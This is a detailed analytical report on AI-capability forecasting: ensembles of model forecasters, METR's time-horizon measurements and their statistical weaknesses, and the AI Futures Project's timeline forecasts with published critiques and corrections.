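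The scoring scale gives 0 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best available team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. Excluding the fine-tuned model lowered it by 0.6 points, and excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. In a separate test with continuous weights, mixing GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while including the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7.

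These gains are small and probably too high, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on. They give no confidence intervals and treat only the ranking of the models' contributions as robust, though even that ranking could change because there were only 113 questions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found less benefit from diversity in the Fermi estimates they collected. Teams that mixed five small models of similar accuracy had 6.6% lower error than teams drawn from a single model. But none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team drawn from the most accurate model alone. Across mixtures of five models, a team's error correlated at 0.98 with its members' average error and only −0.10 with how strongly their errors were correlated.

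The two results are compatible. In the Metaculus test, the models' individual scores were within a few points of each other, so diversity decided which team was best. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models differed much more in accuracy, and including a bad one hurt the panel more than its independence helped. In the statistical model in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a set of less accurate but more varied models can also do better, although shared errors still limit its accuracy.

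Variety is also easy to produce artificially. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. The spread within teams grew more than fourfold, but the teams' error changed by about 1% at most. A wide spread produced this way is no better a measure of the panel's real uncertainty than a narrow one.

### What language models forecast about AI

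*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark for testing forecasts of scientific advances. One part contains questions about the future, including some about the best scores AI systems will reach on well-known tests. Those questions gave the best score as of April 2026. The six models in the study were GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and LLaMA 3.3.

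| Test | Best score, April 2026 | Forecasts for October 2026 | Forecasts for October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | 59–68% | 62–74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 68–75% | 73–82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 95.2–96.5% | 96.2–97.8% |
| MMMLU | 92.6% | 93.3–94.2% | 94.0–95.8% |

Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMMLU has general knowledge questions. The forecasts for GPQA Diamond and MMMLU are close together partly because scores near 100% leave little room to disagree. The forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam agree less than they appear to, because every model started from the same published score and added only its own expected gain. For the six months to October 2026, the expected gains without tools ranged from 2.2 to 11.2 points, a fivefold difference.

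Some of the forecasts were suspiciously similar. Four of the six models forecast exactly 94.2% on MMMLU for October 2026, and Claude and LLaMA both forecast 62% without tools and 71% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam. Other forecasts were inconsistent. For example, DeepSeek R1 forecast that the best score without tools on that exam would be 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later, although the best score to date cannot fall.

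The six forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam without tools in October 2026 have a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 65%. No one has measured the error correlation on questions like this one, but if it matched Spiro's figure of 0.77, the interval would run from 52% to 73%. Scores below 56.8% are impossible because the best score was already that high, but scores between 65% and 73% are a real possibility that the narrower interval excludes.

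Even the wider interval assumes that the models share no bias, and CUSP gives some reason to suspect that they do. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6%. It reached 83% in May 2026, but every model predicted a later date. For scientific advances made after their training data ended, the models' median errors ranged from 4 to 26 months too late.

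The benchmark's design exaggerates this lateness. It includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026 and leaves out slower ones for which a late date would have been right. The OSWorld example has a similar problem, because a forecast of when something will happen can be scored soon only if the event happens soon. The models' forecasts of AI progress may well be too slow, but these figures do not show by how much.

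### What their agreement is worth

The six models' training data ended between October 2023 and August 2025. Much of what they learned about the pace of AI came from public text, such as company announcements, reports of test results and published predictions. If most people writing about AI expected steady gains, models trained on that text would forecast the same. Their agreement would then be evidence of what people wrote before the training cutoffs, and someone who had already read that commentary would learn little from it. A forecaster who averaged the panel with published human predictions might also count the same opinions twice.

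Averaging is still useful. The squared error of the average forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the forecaster doesn't have to guess which model is best. Spiro's study cost about $20 to $30 for some 1,700 forecasts, so even an 8% reduction in error is good value. That reduction justifies an interval 8% narrower than one suited to a single model, whereas treating the three models as independent would make it 42% narrower.

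Learned weights and fine-tuning can also restore some independence. Learned weights do not help with forecasts of AI capabilities several years ahead, because the panel has no record on such questions to learn from. Fine-tuning is more promising. In a test by Aitchison and colleagues, a fine-tuned model made predictions that differed from those of most leading models and scored about as well. However, the model was trained and tested on questions with known answers, and it is unknown whether it would be equally independent on a question about AI in 2035.

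Another option is to give the models different evidence. One could receive data on computing investment, another the history of test scores and another a list of past forecasts that failed. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that evaluations report how much the models' evidence overlaps as well as how diverse the models are. If models from five companies all work from the same search results, they don't have five independent sets of evidence.

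Test scores can also be used to measure the correlation between models' errors on questions about AI itself, because new results arrive every few months. CUSP includes 59 leaderboard results with known dates. If a panel's errors on 59 independent questions had a correlation of 0.77, the 95% interval for the true value would run from 0.64 to 0.86, and three models would provide as much information as 1.1 to 1.3 independent ones. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Until someone makes this measurement, a forecaster should give the whole panel about the weight of one forecaster, regardless of its size.

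## METR's time horizon: many curves fitted to one dataset

Many forecasts of AI capabilities start from one dataset. METR, a non-profit organisation, tests AI models on software tasks and gives each model a time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR publishes much of the data, so other researchers have fitted their own curves to it, and METR's staff have tried a dozen. These fits form an ensemble whose members rely on the same tasks and the same figures for how long humans take to do them.

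### From task attempts to a trend line

Alexander Barry explains the calculation in METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

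METR first needs a human time for every task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

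Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). For example, an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 roughly describe Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These values imply a 91% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 80% on a 71-minute task and 30% on a 48-hour task.

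METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

METR fits a straight trend line to the logarithms of the horizons against the AI models' release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time. In METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months.

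METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each new sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa reports having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between AI models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their horizons together.

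### Where the measure stands

A time horizon can be estimated well only if the task suite contains enough tasks that the AI model fails. The enlarged suite that METR (2026) released in January already had relatively few such tasks for the newest AI models. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy the estimate was.

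METR's intervals are so wide that its results can hardly show whether a forecast was right. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, soon judged that forecast much too conservative. Yet METR's interval for Opus 4.6 already extended beyond both ends of the forecast range.

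In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours) and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. METR now warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

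METR's latest update, from 20 November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI models do worse on work that needs judgement. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The reanalyses that follow all use the older tasks.

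### Twelve curves for one AI model

The logistic curve can distort the results for strong AI models. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted slope shallower. Because the curve has a single slope parameter, this also raises the predicted success on long tasks and therefore the 50% horizon.

Barry demonstrated the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

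Barry then tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One gives all AI models the same slope. Some multiply the predicted success by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others use curves that approach certainty more slowly. A few smooth the observed success rates instead of fitting a formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold between methods and the 80% horizon about 2-fold. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, which puts it between about 8 and 12 hours.

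Barry also tested how well the methods predict new results by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The curve with a shared slope did best, but several others did nearly as well, so the test leaves much of the disagreement unresolved.

Treating this disagreement as the uncertainty would give a horizon of 8 to 12 hours, but the bootstrap interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Dropping the 15% of tasks that are publicly available lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a larger change than any alternative curve produced. Removing them generally moved other AI models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%.

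Most of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. The success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6 on one of them, and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem. The high scores therefore seem genuine, but they show how much a few tasks can change the result.

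### Errors that the fits have in common

The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AI models.

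To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows the result for four of the curves. The uncorrected figures are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, all tasks | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks only, corrected for noise |
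|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic, success multiplied by 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

Without the correction, the highest estimate is about 1.4 times the lowest. With the correction and only private tasks, it is less than 1.1 times the lowest, but the estimates are between a third and more than a half lower. Neither set of figures is certain to be right, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction from noise anywhere between 0 and 60%. Still, a reader who saw only one column could not have used the agreement within it to judge how much the other columns would differ.

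This follows from the logistic formula, which depends only on the ratio of t to h. If METR has overestimated every human time by the same factor, every version of the curve overestimates h by that factor too, and the ratios between the versions' estimates stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by a constant moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

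An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the time-horizon trend. Kwa reports a colleague's concern that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human completion times. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time. He has asked METR for the data to check this.

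METR has found one shared error in its calculations. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the error lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Comparing the AI models' curves could not have exposed the error, because it affected all of them.

The kind of task is another source of error that the curves share. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* objects that METR's tasks are all precisely specified and automatically checkable, and that companies can train AI models on such tasks. The horizons may therefore overstate what AI models can do on other kinds of tasks. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer.

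Data from AI companies also suggest shorter horizons. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore no more than a few hours, whereas an AI model measured in May had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's suite.

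Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap may come from the human completion times METR uses. Its contractors start with little knowledge of the project, and by one estimate Naam cites, an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizons would still be three to four times longer.

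METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains. A critic writing at Transformer argues that many of the benchmarks used in those domains also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that companies tune their AI models for all of these benchmarks. If so, the trends have correlated errors, and their agreement adds little independent support for METR's result.

### Four trends through the same points

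Forecasting requires a further choice, the shape of the trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two separate steps with a single Bayesian model, which estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the abilities of the AI models together. A task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time, plus a random amount, because some one-hour tasks are harder than others. Ability follows one of four curves over time:

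- A linear curve, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially.
- A quadratic curve, which makes it grow faster than exponentially.
- A power law, which allows faster or slower growth, although the data favoured faster.
- A saturating curve, which levels off at a ceiling.

All four fit the past about equally well, judged by their stated probabilities and by their predictions of observations left out of the fit. But they give different dates for when the 50% horizon will reach one month and when it will reach 125 years, a length that the AI Futures Project has used to estimate when coding will be automated.

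| Trend in ability | One-month horizon, mean date | 95% interval | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
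| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

Moss appears to count a month as about 720 hours, which includes every hour on the calendar, whereas Kwa counts 167 working hours. Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for the linear trend. At that rate, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at the end of 2025 would reach 167 hours in autumn 2027 and 720 hours in summer 2028, and only the later date is close to the one Moss gives.

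METR uses an exponential trend partly because it fitted the data for AI models released up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling, so a forecaster still has to decide how likely one is.

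Kwa suggested in a comment on Moss's post that data going back to 2019 would rule out some of the shapes. Moss added the older AI models and still found little difference in how well the shapes fit. For a fifth shape, in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date, the data barely changed the range of dates that Moss had assumed at the start.

New results have not settled the matter either. If the time horizon had doubled every 4.3 months after Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months later. METR's estimate of 12 hours suggests faster growth, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes 7.

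### What the weights do to the forecast

The four trends are fitted to one dataset, so they belong in a mixture. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster finds all four equally plausible. The table compares the resulting chances of a one-month horizon with those from the three growing trends alone, treating each of Moss's intervals as a normal distribution.

| One-month horizon reached by | Three growing trends, equal weights | All four trends, equal weights |
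|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 36% | 27% |
| End of 2028 | 94% | 71% |
| End of 2029 | over 99% | 75% |
| Almost never | about 0% | 25% |

The three growing trends give a median date of about March 2028 for a one-month horizon. Including the saturating trend moves the median only to about June 2028, but it puts a quarter of the probability on a one-month horizon almost never arriving. A 95% interval from the mixture would therefore have no upper end. The saturating trend gives no date to average with the others, so a range built from the other three, such as spring 2027 to spring 2029, omits this possibility.

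The 25% comes from the chosen weights, not from METR's data. Moss included the saturating curve without any particular argument for it, and continued growth since then makes an early ceiling less likely. A forecaster who gave that curve a weight of 10% would put the chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2028 at 85%. Reasonable people could choose either weight, so a published forecast should state which one it uses.

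### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also argued that METR had overstated its 80% horizons roughly tenfold. The argument depends on whether "80% success on one-hour tasks" refers to a one-hour task of average difficulty or to one picked at random. Suppose an AI model has a 99% chance of success on the easy half of all one-hour tasks and a 50% chance on the hard half. Its chance is 91% on a task of average difficulty, midway between easy and hard on the logistic scale, but only about 75% on a task picked at random. The two definitions agree at a 50% success rate, because hard tasks then lower the average by as much as easy ones raise it.

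Moss thought METR was reporting results for tasks of average difficulty. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition, because each curve is fitted to all the tasks of a given length, including the unusually hard ones. Moss conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but did not accept that METR was measuring success on random tasks either.

The two sides' estimates still differed widely. For what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for random tasks. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry had built a separate Bayesian model using the random-task definition, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's.

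The two statisticians' answers differed by roughly a factor of ten, although they used the same definition and much the same data. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks for which METR had only an expert's estimate of the human time. Moss's method treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes random tasks look riskier. Barry calculated the horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

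The definition also affects the forecasts. With the linear trend, an 80% horizon of one month arrives in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and in October 2030 for random ones, 20 months later. Moss says the definition changes the forecasts by no more than about a year, which is roughly true of the faster trends but not of the linear one.

### Is a tenfold increase always the same step?

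METR's curves, and all four of Moss's trends, assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks should then add as much difficulty for AI models as going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve that could bend but never fall, and used the same spline for every AI model. Barry had tried a separate spline for each AI model without beating the shared-slope logistic curve, probably because each spline had too little data.

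The shared spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Longer tasks there were barely harder for AI models, so a rise in the time horizon from 4 minutes to 15 may reflect only a small gain in ability. Elsewhere, the spline was close to the straight line METR assumes.

A second version of their model also allowed for differences between task families and for correlation between repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, the standard curve would predict all passes or all fails in about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts, but the actual figure was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than eight independent results, and more attempts cannot make up for a shortage of tasks.

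Nguyen and Fithian then divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions of their model did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Much of the improvement was for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, all the curves nearly coincided, so the better method barely changes the most recent horizon estimates.

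They also plotted each AI model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into a task length. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's. METR's straight trend may therefore be a trend in general ability at software tasks, which forecasters could extend without knowing anything about longer tasks. But to predict when that ability will be enough for a one-month task, forecasters need to know how difficult such tasks are.

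No task in METR's older suite takes more than 30 hours. A calendar month is 24 times as long, and 125 years is more than 36,000 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could rise more slowly or more steeply beyond 30 hours, and that checks on a straight-line fit would not detect the change. Either change would shift the dates given by all of Moss's growing trends in the same direction.

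### Writing the forecast down

Based on data available in early 2026, a fair forecast from these results is a 70 to 85% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI model will succeed half the time on METR-style software tasks that take a person a calendar month. The estimate is 70% if one gives an early levelling-off a 25% chance, and 85% if one gives it a 10% chance. Confidence in this forecast is low because the tasks behind it take a person at most 30 hours.

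The percentages cover uncertainty about how fast ability grows along each trend and about how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. They cover the choice among the four trends only through the assumed weights. The table shows what they leave out and how that would change the date if the horizon follows Moss's linear trend and doubles every 4.3 months.

| Left out of the percentages | Effect on the date |
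|---|---|
| Human times wrong by a factor of 2.3 throughout | 5 months earlier or later |
| Difficulty rising half as steeply beyond 30 hours | 10 months earlier |
| Difficulty rising twice as steeply beyond 30 hours | 20 months later |
| A month defined as 167 working hours | 9 months earlier |
| An 80% success rate instead of 50% | 5 to 25 months later |
| Visual computer use instead of METR's software tasks | about 2 years later |

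The last three rows change what the forecast is about, so careful wording can deal with them. The other rows are possible errors in the forecast itself, and fitting more curves to the same tasks would not reduce them. To reduce them, METR would need to time more people on long tasks, including tasks well beyond 30 hours.

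## The AI Futures Project: three forecasting methods that agreed

Moss's four curves ran through the same points but gave different forecasts. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecast the date of one milestone with three methods, each starting from a different kind of measurement. Kokotajlo's three dates, by contrast, were nearly the same, and he took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. Whether the agreement justifies that depends on how much the methods share. The group's first published forecast helps show how much they do, because a critic published a detailed critique of it.

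### Two methods in April 2025

In April 2025 the group published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. To support the date, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

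Their first method extended METR's time-horizon trend, starting from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, and Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. Each gave a 40 to 45% chance that every doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

The second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. The forecasters estimated when AI systems would match the best humans on these tasks, then how long they would need to cross further gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. Lifland's median guesses for the gaps add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Eighteen of those months come from lengthening the time horizon, which the forecasters calculated in much the same way as in the first method.

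Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also used the second method. The table gives each median date for the superhuman coder, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmark method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
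| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's final view, after adjusting a forecasting model's output for what the model leaves out. Lifland's benchmark method gave a median of December 2028, and Lifland moved it to 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the change allowed for the possibility that the model was based on confused thinking, badly framed or missing important factors.

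Lifland's median changed by about a year between methods, but forecasters using the benchmark method had medians up to five years apart. The agreement between Lifland and Jurkovic on the first method is also weaker than it looks, because their thresholds differed about 80-fold. At a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, that difference would put their dates 28 months apart. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap shrinks to less than eight months. Their dates were close largely because both gave so much weight to the same accelerating curve.

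### What the critic found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the forecast and its code. One objection concerned the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

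The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029 whatever its starting value, even if it was only a few nanoseconds in 2025. The 10% was a guess, but the original version treated it as certain. At 8%, the 45 months become 56.

The benchmark method also used less data than it seemed to. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI systems would reach the top human level in 2026. But titotal found that the simulation did not use the fit and instead drew the date from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Although the write-up listed these ranges and Lifland explained that the fit had informed them, a reader could easily have taken the fitted curve for an input.

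A graph that the authors circulated caused similar confusion. It showed a curve rising steeply through past time horizons, but no version of the forecasting model had produced that curve. To show how little the data narrowed the forecast, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible explanation for any points it missed. The resulting forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

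### One bug in both methods

Both methods allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 in early 2025 and would multiply it by 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland meant to interpolate only the part of this multiplier above 1, which would grow from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, that part would be the geometric mean, 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point.

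The critic exposed the bug by running the calculation backwards. For 2022 it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI assistance was slowing research down. As with the error in METR's fitting procedure, comparing the methods' results could not have revealed the bug, because it made both methods' dates too early.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* estimated that the bug shifted the median by about nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with some smaller ones the group made itself, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. When Lifland revised both methods in May 2025, each median moved two years later, to 2029 and 2030. The gap between them was still one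 year, so anyone who judged the forecast by that gap would have trusted the old and new dates equally.

Lifland's earlier shift to 2030 now looks well judged. It allowed for errors that nobody had yet found, and those found later were in the expected direction. One success isn't enough to determine how large such an adjustment should be, but it is better evidence than the closeness of the two original medians.

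The group disagreed that its forecasting model was bad. It argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that a flawed calculation combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It also defended the accelerating curve. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, so if such a system ever arrives, the trend must at some point rise faster than any exponential. This is a good argument that the shift to faster growth happens eventually, but it does not establish when the shift begins or how sharp it is.

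The group conceded more about how it had presented the forecast. It apologised for the graph, in which it had since found a bug, and added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The disclaimer would have been most useful in April, before the scenario reached a wide audience.

### A "delay" in the newspapers

In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. It still used METR's trend to estimate when coding would be automated, but it treated the inputs to AI research in more detail and assumed that AI would speed up that research less before then. With Lifland's parameters, the forecast date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than in the old model.

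Newspapers reported that Kokotajlo, who had predicted an AI catastrophe, had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint from the Guardian, began by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

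The AI Futures Project replied that these articles had compared two different statistics. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, while the new dates came from running the forecasting model with every parameter at its median. The articles had also credited Kokotajlo with dates based on Lifland's parameters, which the group's website displayed by default. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

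In forecasts like these, the mode usually comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, for example, 40% of the probability falls in the ten months before the median, while the next 40% is spread over more than two years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts for the same milestone later, but not from 2027 to 2034. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, which the group defines as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The three-year shift reported by The Independent was therefore about the right size, but the dates were wrong and it was partly attributed to the wrong person. Readers can misread a published date in this way unless the forecaster,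 the milestone and the statistic are named beside it.

The next revision instead moved the forecasts earlier. The new forecasting model's main milestone was the Automated Coder, which is somewhat less demanding than the superhuman coder. An AI system qualifies when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

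Some of the reasons were new measurements. After METR's results from early 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also made a judgement call, cutting the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With doublings every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

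### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had grown unhappy with relying on time horizons. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate, which can change the predicted date enormously. The update therefore added two other methods.

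The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In the simplest version this quantity doubles at a constant rate:

months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, d is the number of months it takes the uplift minus 1 to double, and U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder has arrived. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 5 months for d and 20 for U. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

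All three inputs are partly guesses. Kokotajlo settled on 2 for today's uplift. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave answers with a geometric mean of 4. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

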